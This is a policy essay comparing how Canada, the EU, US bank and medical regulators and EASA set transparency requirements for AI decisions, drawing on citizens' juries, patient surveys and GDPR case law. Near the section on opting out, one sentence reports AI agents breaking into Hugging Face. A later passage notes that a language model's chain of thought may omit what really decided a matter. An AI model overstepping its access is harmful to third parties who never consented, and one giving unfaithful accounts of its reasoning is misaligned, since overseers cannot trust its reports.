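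Departments have also lacked a clear standard to meet. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff paper written before the 2023 amendments, found it unclear what counted as a "meaningful explanation". In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that departments had asked what bar they needed to meet on this and "unfortunately, that wasn't developed". The report also noted that departments didn't have to release their peer reviews. The 2023 amendments changed this by requiring them to publish each review or a plain-language summary.

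The number of systems that have escaped assessment is unclear. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. In November 2025, the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 percent of these systems were for internal use, so most probably didn't need an assessment. But the register contains little about the discretion and training of the people who work with each system, so readers can't easily tell which systems influence decisions about the public. Das and colleagues warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise".

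The immigration department has a better record of publishing. It had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. One covers the models that sort visitor visa applications, a system the department rated Level II. Its briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* explains that the models direct files to officers and, in some straightforward cases, automatically approve eligibility, which is one part of the decision.

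When a system can approve people but not refuse them, those it doesn't approve may still wait longer, even though the system seems a reasonable candidate for a moderate rating. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), by Das, Ahmed and colleagues, compared the official assessment and peer review of these models with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited impact, but applicants couldn't work out from them how the system reached decisions, so they pieced together explanations from one another's cases. The researchers concluded that the assessment didn't adequately capture the effects of waiting.

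Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and an applicant can't tell whether a model, an officer or a backlog caused a delay. But the department had met its duty to publish, and these applicants still didn't have an explanation they could use.

A department can also argue that a tool falls outside the rules. The immigration department uses software called Chinook to condense visa files for officers, and immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the condensed version. The department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, makes no decisions and isn't AI. The directive's definition is wider, covering any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, but departments make the initial decision about whether a tool fits it.

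### "Sufficiently transparent" in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one demanding category, high-risk, rather than four levels like Canada's, and sets a flexible standard within it. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding on public benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output.

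Article 13 does not require an interpretable model. A hospital might be able to interpret a score of 0.8 by reading in the instructions that 80 percent of patients with that score turned out to have the disease, even though no doctor can follow how the model reached it. A caseworker who must justify refusing one claimant would need more than such a statistic.

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Oversight is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control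 and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a mistaken match could lead to an arrest.

For most of the listed purposes, the developer decides whether its own system meets both articles. It prepares technical documentation, does an internal assessment and declares that the system complies. National authorities can inspect the system later and order corrections. Products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, go through that process instead. A developer can also conclude that a system with a listed purpose isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

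Technical standards are supposed to define "sufficiently" more precisely. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding part of the Act. A developer can choose another method but has to show that it works equally well. The standards committees, in which industry experts are heavily represented, may therefore have more influence on the transparency level than the legislators who wrote Article 13.

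The late standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Nobody can audit how developers apply Articles 13 and 14, because developers don't have to comply with them yet.

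A standard could require developers to state which conclusions each explanation does and doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank tells her she would have got it with $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 can't hurt her chances. With a complex model, either assumption could be false, and neither she nor the loan officer could tell from the explanation.

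Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that would add the missing limits. For one model trained on old German credit data, the card advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. It says that having more wouldn't invalidate the advice, but that opening a checking account or changing jobs might. Günther and colleagues argue that such cards might help implement some of the Act's provisions. The cards would also shift responsibility from the person who receives an explanation to whoever provides it. In the loan example, the bank would have to establish where its advice stops being true. Article 86 of the Act gives affected people a separate right to an explanation.

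Data-protection authorities are already similarly flexible about oversight. In a checklist for automated decisions, the EU's own data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter methods where it is low. Organisations seem to interpret such duties unevenly in Britain, where a draft impact assessment from the data regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that they have been inconsistent in putting meaningful human involvement into practice.

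### When a bank can accept less explanation

US regulators issued guidance on how banks should check their models in 2011, before either the Canadian directive or the AI Act, and revised it in 2026. In the 2011 version, they asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. They also expected more rigorous checks for models that mattered more to the bank.

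Under this approach, the bank's own validators judge first whether they understand a model well enough. They can examine its theory and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened and test it under unusual conditions. Supervisors then examine how well the bank does this. The guidance set no minimum score for explainability, so a bank might use an opaque model to flag suspicious card payments while requiring a scorecard for mortgages. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit still applies.

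*Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps financial supervisors, argued that supervisors might have to recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank could use a complex model that nobody could fully explain if the model performed better and the bank assessed and managed the risks, with adequate safeguards.

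The institute was more cautious about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. It suggested that supervisors could restrict complex AI models to certain types of risk, or apply an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower this requirement by using its own model. Under the international Basel rules, for example, the floor is 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. If the standard method gives 100, the bank has to use at least 72.5, even if its own model gives 50.

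Unlike an explanation, this protection limits the damage an error can do even if the supervisor doesn't know why the model produced 50. A benefits agency could do something similar by letting an opaque model approve claims or schedule reviews but never stop a payment. This works less well if being sent for review is itself harmful, as it was in Amsterdam.

The institute's argument depends on measuring the better performance correctly. A bank learns within weeks whether a flagged card payment was fraudulent, but it may need years to learn whether a mortgage model works in a recession. It also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. So the argument for accepting less explanation is strongest for models whose mistakes can be detected quickly.

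### Medicine

US law gives developers of medical software a reason to make it transparent. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

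Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, the developer should describe in plain language the software's purpose, the data it uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in validation. The doctor should also be able to see the patient information that led to the recommendation. The FDA became more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it still expects the doctor to be able to review the basis for that recommendation.

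Some software can't use this exemption, however readable it is. Software that analyses medical images is a device, and the FDA doesn't expect doctors to be able to review a recommendation independently when an emergency leaves them no time.

The law lets a developer either make the basis of its tool's advice reviewable or take an opaque tool through the FDA's process for medical devices, which requires evidence that the tool is safe and effective for its intended use. This is the clearest case in which evidence of performance can replace an explanation.

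The exemption has a weakness, because it requires only that a doctor be able to review the advice, even if she never does. A developer could meet the condition with a clear account of the software's logic that busy doctors never open, and those doctors would be using a tool the FDA hadn't reviewed. And in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes.

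The US health department has a separate rule for companies that make certified electronic health-record software. From January 2025, those that supply predictive tools had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer checked it for fairness. Because this is a disclosure requirement, the model itself can be opaque. To reduce the burden on developers, the department proposed removing the requirement in December 2025. A hospital could still ask for the same information when it buys a tool, but a small hospital has less power to insist on it.

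### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) varies its requirements with the role that people play. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides systems into three levels:

1. At Level 1, the system assists a person, either by improving what she can perceive or by supporting her decisions.
2. At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system can carry out some decisions while she supervises.
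3. At Level 3, the system acts with little or no human supervision.

The paper gives detailed guidance only for the first two. It separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot or air traffic controller needs during operations. A tool that only improves what a pilot can see needs to give her little explanation during operations. Once the system starts recommending or making decisions, its developer has to work out what the pilot needs to know about each relevant output, how much detail she can use and when she should get it.

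The required level of transparency depends partly on how much time the user has, because even a correct explanation can be dangerous if it distracts a pilot. If a system recommends an immediate climb to avoid another aircraft, the pilot may need to know only where that aircraft is and whether the system is working within the conditions its developer designed it for. The full reasons can wait until after landing. An air traffic controller choosing between routes half an hour ahead has time to use a comparison of fuel, weather and traffic.

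EASA also has more control over the result than most of the regulators described here. The developer proposes how it will meet each objective and collects the evidence, but EASA must be satisfied before the equipment goes into service. Aviation is largely outside the AI Act's direct requirements, and the EU is instead bringing similar requirements into aviation law.

### Who makes the judgement

| Rules | Who judges first | Who can check | Can better performance reduce the explanation required? |
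|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | Experts it selects, from Level II; the Treasury Board at Level IV | Barely |
| EU AI Act, most listed purposes | The developer | National authorities, usually afterwards | Not expressly |
| US bank guidance | The bank's validators | Bank supervisors | The Financial Stability Institute favours allowing it, with safeguards |
| US rules on advice to doctors | The developer | The FDA, before use if the tool isn't exempt | Yes, if the developer goes through FDA review |
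| EASA's concept paper | The developer | EASA, before use | The paper ties explanation to the person's role instead |

The form that Canada's employment insurance department used included a question about how effective the system would be, but few risk points depended on the answer. The department predicted that the system would be "very effective" and got no risk points for that question.

Higher stakes generally raise the requirement under all these rules, but in Canada and the EU the extra scrutiny depends on the department or developer first judging its own system honestly and competently. The Treasury Board considers a Canadian system only if the department's own answers put it at Level IV. An EU developer that decides its system does only preparatory work may never have to show that it is sufficiently transparent. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer can't avoid EASA's scrutiny by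 giving its own equipment a low score.

Outside approval before use is expensive, and a government could hardly put every sorting tool through something like aircraft certification. It could instead check a random sample of low scores. If officials re-scored 20 of 200 Level I systems each year, a department that understated a system's risks would have a one in ten chance of being caught that year. The officials would also learn how often departments get the level wrong.

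If a system's performance is supposed to make up for a missing explanation, someone also has to publish how it performs in use. The employment insurance department could have done this with little extra work, since its officers were already checking a random sample of the claims the model marked as unchanged. If they recalculated 1,000 of these and found that 30 claimants were owed more money, the department could report that about 3 percent of the closures left someone underpaid. Claimants and reviewers could then judge whether "little to no impact" was the right answer.

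## What do affected people want, and what are they owed?

In the decisions described so far, departments, developers and regulators set the transparency level with little input from the people affected, often assuming that those people want explanations. Researchers have asked more than 20,000 patients and members of the public whether they do, and the answers depend heavily on what people would have to give up for an explanation.

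### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public, who hear expert witnesses for several days, discuss the evidence and then vote on a question of policy. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes those decisions less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match England's population, and paid each juror £500.

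The ICO, Britain's data regulator, helped commission the juries for its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, whose accuracy figures appear in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A, an expert system | 75% | Full: a person can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B, a random forest | 85% | Partial: a person can learn which facts matter, but not how |
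| C, a deep-learning system | 95% | None |

They then voted on which system an organisation should use in four situations:

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors mainly wanted the right answer quickly. They thought that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis, and that a patient offered a kidney mostly needs to know that she has a match. One juror compared her to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors also saw less use for an explanation when the patient can't change the facts behind the result.

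A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use feedback to do better next time. Jurors cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that a job has one best candidate. Jurors argued most passionately about the offenders. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending, or worried that it would learn from biased data. Some wanted an officer to be able to discuss the decision with the offender. Others favoured the most accurate system because they thought it would protect the public or correct for the prejudices of individual officers.

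The juries' organisers assumed that more explainable systems are less accurate, which is often untrue of scoring models. They chose figures that would give jurors a clear choice, whether or not real systems perform that way. Jurors also knew exactly how accurate each system was, which a real patient or hospital may not. The ICO concedes that the design left out how robust the systems were, and that the questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision rather than the minority who get a wrong one. A patient the system wrongly passed over for a kidney might not find the lottery comparison persuasive.

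The choice of witnesses may also have affected the jurors' views. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

The assumed gap in accuracy was also very large. System A makes 25 mistakes in 100 decisions and system C makes 5, so even if staff caught none of C's mistakes, they would have to catch more than 80 percent of A's for A to do less harm. The explainable boosting machines described earlier trailed the best opaque model by only 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. If a readable system made 8 mistakes in 100, a choice the jurors never voted on, staff would have to catch about 38 percent of them to match C.

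### How the question changes the answer

A Danish experiment on medical AI came close to the opposite result. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to imagine that a hospital was using AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Each respondent chose 12 times among three systems that differed in six features, and could also reject all three. From these choices the researchers estimated a utility for each version of a feature, which is a number for how strongly it attracted people. The importance of a feature is roughly

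importance = (its highest utility − its lowest utility) ÷ (the sum of these differences for all features)

Having a doctor take responsibility for the decision came first with 46.8 percent, followed by explanation with 27.3 percent, testing for discrimination with 14.8 percent and performance with 6.6 percent.

Other things being equal, the average Dane would choose AI that performs only as well as a doctor but is as easy to explain as a doctor's decision over AI that performs significantly better but offers no explanation. The first system has a utility of 0.787 (1.106 for the explanation minus 0.319 for the performance), and the second has a utility of −0.569 (0.267 for the performance minus 0.836 for the lack of explanation). By contrast, 31 of the 36 British jurors chose the unexplained system for strokes.

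But the Danish experiment included no system that performed worse than a doctor, because Ploug and colleagues thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt one. This limited how important performance could appear. If they had included such a system and respondents had given it a utility of −2 (an invented figure), performance's share of total importance would have risen from about 7 percent to about 24 percent, overtaking explanation.

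Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. People were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18 points, and approval by the Food and Drug Administration added 11. The survey didn't cover explanations, so it can't show whether people would have accepted worse performance to get one.

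Other studies differ on whether people value explanation more than performance. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Danish experiment with 596 people in Singapore. Explanation accounted for 27.7 percent of the weight in their choices, and performance for about 9 percent. In a German survey of dermatology patients, cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explanation accounted for 26.6 percent and accuracy for 20.6 percent. But *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments and found that people most often ranked effectiveness first, in 17 of 30 uses of medical AI.

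The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and asked about the trade-off directly. About 70 percent of those who answered the question preferred AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path to AI with "a higher accuracy" and a decision path nobody could follow. The figure ranged from 63 percent in Asia to 81 percent in South America. The respondents were patients who happened to be at the participating hospitals, so they don't represent their countries.

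The Danish and British results are compatible if people will give up a little accuracy for a system they can follow, but not 20 percentage points. The words "high" and "higher" suggest a small difference, whereas 75 and 95 percent are far apart. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same people about gaps of different sizes, which would be a cheap and useful experiment.

### Higher stakes pull both ways

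People want more explanation as the stakes rise, at least when they don't have to give anything up for it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva's university hospitals. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept AI in each of five roles. The average rose from about 6.5 for a public chatbot that answers questions about symptoms to more than 7.7 for AI that influences treatment. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do made no detectable difference to the ratings.

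This is useful evidence about priorities, but it is weak for patients because only six of the 31 people originally selected were there as patients, carers or parents, and most of the rest worked at the hospital. Participants also didn't have to accept a less accurate system in return for a higher rating.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain. They asked how important it was that AI be explainable, even if it performed accurately. People thought explainability mattered most for uses such as reviewing parole and least for organising photographs. It also mattered more to them when the AI was allocating something scarce. In one study, they considered explanation important whether the AI was right 60 or 90 percent of the time.

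Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider that ran from a completely accurate system with no explanation to a completely explainable one with no accuracy. The average answer leaned towards accuracy, and it leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that made people want explanations most.

The preference was modest, though, and the effect of the stakes became extremely small when each person saw only one version of a scenario. The slider also made explanation look like a bad trade-off, because one end was a system nobody would want. A regulator could conclude from these studies that stakes matter to people, but could not tell how many errors they would accept in exchange for an explanation.

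Several of the surveys agree more closely about human involvement. In Denmark and Singapore, people cared most that a doctor be responsible for the decision. In Busch and colleagues' survey, 73 percent wanted doctors and AI to diagnose together, with the doctor deciding, and 84 percent of the Geneva participants called the option of human review essential. Patients may therefore care less about understanding the system themselves than about having someone to hold accountable. But a doctor can't exercise that responsibility well if the system gives her nothing to check, so these patients may be asking indirectly for a system doctors can oversee.

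Ploug and colleagues warn that preferences alone can't settle policy. A majority might be content with an unexplained system for sorting offenders, but an offender could still have a right to know why he is being prosecuted.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London defends choices like the jurors' in the medical cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors use both drugs because they work. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can still harm patients. London argues that where knowledge of causes is poor, having good evidence that a system is accurate can matter more than being able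 to explain its results.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had rushed them into intensive care, so sending them home would have been dangerous. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones, without anyone being able to see them.

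The asthma rule would have passed a test on past records. London recommends limiting each system to the specific task for which researchers have shown it is accurate, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding whom to send home. A hospital could run a trial of the second task. A benefits agency would find London's advice harder to follow, because it rarely learns whether the people it doesn't investigate committed fraud, and so can't establish how accurate its fraud model is.

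In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that people subject to powerful institutions have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having the information they need to look after their own interests. Someone who knows the rules a lender uses can plan, for instance by paying off a credit card before she applies for a mortgage. If the lender refuses her, she needs to know how it applied those rules before she can show that it made a mistake or treated her unfairly.

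These two needs are close to the reasons jurors gave for wanting explanations in hiring and criminal justice. They also suggest the jurors may have dismissed explanations too quickly in the kidney case. A patient can't change her blood type, so she has little use for advice on planning. But if the hospital recorded her blood type wrong, she needs to know that the system relied on that record.

An interest in self-advocacy doesn't always require an interpretable model. The lender could publish its rules and show the applicant how they led to her refusal, while using an opaque model to detect stolen cards. The choice is harder when a system that can explain its decisions gets more of them wrong. If an opaque system would wrongly refuse 50 people and an interpretable one 80, then 30 more people would be wrongly refused so that everyone else could plan and object. Some of the 80 would see the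 mistake and get their refusals reversed. If more than 30 did, and none of the 50 could, the interpretable system would leave fewer people wrongly refused.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, argues that critics unfairly hold machines to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect the workings of a judge's brain, and psychologists have found that people often misreport why they did something, but society still accepts a judge's stated reasons. The paper concludes that it is unfair to demand a full account of an algorithm's inner workings when a similar statement of reasons would do.

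The jurors mostly agreed. Only one thought AI should explain a decision where a person normally wouldn't. When the ICO discussed the juries with people from industry and other organisations, some also objected to treating AI as exceptional. Others wanted a higher standard for AI because people give explanations that make themselves look good.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that the comparison covers only a single human mind and leaves out the institutions around it. A judge has to hear both sides and give written reasons, which another court can reject. These procedures exist partly because human judgement is unreliable. An agency that replaces an official with software may remove some of these procedures without noticing.

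Scale is another difference, as the German court pointed out about voting machines. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only her own files wrong, and a colleague may notice, but the same error in a model affects every file.

Even on Zerilli and colleagues' view, equal treatment can require a lot. If a caseworker must give reasons for refusing a claim, so must the software that replaces her, and system C would fail that requirement. A language model's chain of thought looks like the sort of statement Zerilli and colleagues have in mind, since it describes facts and goals in ordinary words. But like a person's account of her own reasoning, it may leave out what decided the matter.

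### Rights to an explanation in EU law

European law gives affected people three main rights against opaque decisions:

| Right | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Usually a human to intervene, a chance to give her view and a chance to contest the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
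| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases such a decision on the output of a high-risk system with a listed purpose | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. Britain has already relaxed its own version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

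The duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. This is often the deployer, but it can be a company that sells scores. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to the credit agency even when someone at the bank signs the refusal letter.

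In February 2025, the court explained what Article 15 requires. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a plan costing about €10 a month, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the assessment had reached this result, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against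 hers and decides how much she may see.

The judgment doesn't require an interpretable model, since a company can produce this kind of explanation for an opaque one. The company might also choose which changes to report, like the bank that doesn't mention that a man would have got the loan. But the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible one that misdescribes the model wouldn't be enough.

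A company that can't give a true explanation is breaking the GDPR, and authorities can fine it or stop it from using the data in this way. It then has to change the model, find a reliable way to explain it, or have a person actually make the decision. The last option may be the cheapest, but it leaves the model as opaque as before. The GDPR can therefore push a company to change a system's design, but it doesn't give the person who complains a right to choose a different one.

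Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. A claimant whose caseworker followed a risk score could ask what part the score played. The deployer has to answer, so it has a reason to ask the developer for a system that can provide that information. But the article's phrase "main elements of the decision" is vague. A deployer might say that the claimant had a high score and that the caseworker agreed with it, and courts haven't settled whether that is enough. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

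The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may be hard to use before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also excludes most diagnostic software, which the Act treats as high-risk because it is a medical device. Article 86 covers only a separate list of purposes, which includes hiring, credit and policing. Whether or not lawmakers intended it, the result resembles the jurors' votes, since the article gives people a right to an explanation in hiring and criminal justice but not for a stroke diagnosis.

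### Opting out

These rights mostly take effect after someone has chosen the system. An opt-out would let each person make part of the choice beforehand. A hospital could let patients choose between an opaque diagnostic aid and a doctor working without it, so patients who disagree about how much explanations matter could each have what they want.

An opt-out works only if the alternative is practical. A claimant who must wait six months for a caseworker if she refuses the software will probably accept it. Opting out also changes only her own case. The agency will have bought one system for everybody, and it has little reason to buy another if 3 percent of claimants refuse.

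Most people also can't judge what they are choosing between. Bracic and colleagues observe that patients probably can't evaluate a medical system's performance. In their survey, people were no less likely to choose AI trained on data that overrepresented white, male and wealthy people than AI whose training data they knew nothing about. They were more likely to choose a system if a regulator or a respected hospital had approved it, which suggests that many would rather rely on someone competent to check it. A patient can say how much she would value an explanation, but someone else has to measure what she would give up to get it.

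Some choices also affect other people. Suppose patients waiting for kidneys could choose between the juries' systems A and C, and that accuracy means the share of kidneys that go to a suitable recipient. If 100 kidneys go to patients who chose A, 25 are wasted, compared with 5 under C. Those 20 additional wasted kidneys could have gone to other people on the waiting list, who had no say in the choice. One juror made a similar point about wasted kidneys. A hospital therefore has good reason to use one matching system for everybody, and to let patients influence which one it uses.

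AI agents can put people at risk who have no connection to the system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's users had no decision to appeal and had never been given a chance to refuse. Nobody can identify such people in advance, so individual consent can't protect them.

### Panels, consultation and vetoes

A representative panel can make a choice that individuals can't make separately. The British jurors had five days and could question expert witnesses, so their votes were probably better informed than survey answers. But each jury of 18 was a small sample. On hiring, six of the Manchester jurors chose system B, compared with 14 in Coventry. If 56 percent of the public favoured B, as the jurors did overall, support in a jury of 18 could range from about 33 to 78 percent by chance alone. The two juries were at opposite ends of that range, so relying on only one might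 have led to the wrong conclusion.

A panel's conclusions also depend on who writes the question. An agency could improve on the British design by giving jurors error rates measured on its own past cases and including several readable systems among the options. It could also call witnesses who had suffered from a wrong decision, and let jurors reject every system, as the Danish respondents could. Jurors are well placed to say how many needless investigations they would accept to catch one more fraudulent claim, but they aren't needed to work out how many each system would cause.

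Consulting affected people is easier to arrange, but also easier for officials to ignore. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Lighthouse and its partners reported that the council objected to the project, but the city ran the live pilot anyway. Members didn't need to know how boosting machines work to object to treating applicants as suspects. The AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but only suggests that they involve representatives of the people affected.

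German employees have something closer to a veto than Amsterdam's welfare applicants, who could only advise. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring workers' behaviour or performance without the agreement of the works council, which the employees elect. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI has also been entitled to bring in an expert, normally at the employer's expense. The council can therefore find out what the system does before accepting it, and could make a readable design a condition of its agreement.

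## Should the minimum be fixed or set case by case?

German works councils bargain over one system at a time, whereas American lenders have to give reasons for every refusal, whatever model they use. A legislature setting a transparency level can copy either approach or combine them.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow worked out when it is better for lawmakers to settle in advance what a law requires. A rule settles this before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of it for a court or official to decide afterwards. Kaplow gives the example of water pollution in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and let a court decide later which ones those are.

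Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to do the research first. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to work out what a court would decide, and then the court has to decide it. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if

extra cost of writing the rule < number of cases × extra cost of applying a standard to each case

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule on credit refusals costs $2 million more to write than a standard, and that the standard costs $500 more to apply to each disputed refusal. The rule recovers its extra cost after 4,000 disputes, which a large country could reach quickly. Now suppose that a rule for frontier models also costs $2 million more to write, that regulators review ten models a year, and that a standard costs $100,000 more to apply to each. This rule would take two years to recover its extra cost, and developers might have changed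 their designs by then.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. This favours rules for frontier models, even though there are few such models, because changing a model's architecture after training is expensive.

The choice between "fixed" and "case by case" combines two questions that Kaplow separates, how finely a law distinguishes between cases and when someone decides what it requires. A tax code settles a huge amount of detail in advance, while a jury applying an open-ended standard may consider only a few facts. Canada's questionnaire for government AI sets different requirements for different systems, but the government published how answers are scored beforehand. The EU's AI Act requires every high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent", yet nobody knows exactly what that means. Technical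 standards will make the phrase work more like a rule. Similarly, in Kaplow's pollution example, a ban on "hazardous" substances has almost the same effect as a list of banned substances if everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study.

A government can vary the transparency level by use without letting each deployer choose its own. According to Kaplow, detailed rules are most valuable where harm varies widely and people can easily find out which category they belong to. Most drivers can ignore complicated rules on transporting dangerous cargo because they never carry any. In the same way, a florist who uses AI to order stock could ignore detailed rules on fraud scoring.

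Detailed rules have a drawback when people report on themselves. Kaplow notes that some will gather information just to find the best way to report what they do. A Canadian department with 61 mitigation points has a reason to look for one more, since the extra point might remove the need for a human decision, even though it may do nothing for claimants.

### Design, performance and management

Lawmakers also have to decide what to regulate. For a benefits agency's fraud software, they could use:

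- a design standard, which specifies how to build the software, for example as a sum of no more than 15 curves
- a performance standard, which specifies a result, for example that caseworkers catch at least half of the software's errors
- management-based regulation, which makes the agency work out how the software could fail, plan for those failures and keep records.

For language models, an architecture rule is a design standard and an outcome rule is a performance standard. Canada's directive is largely management-based.

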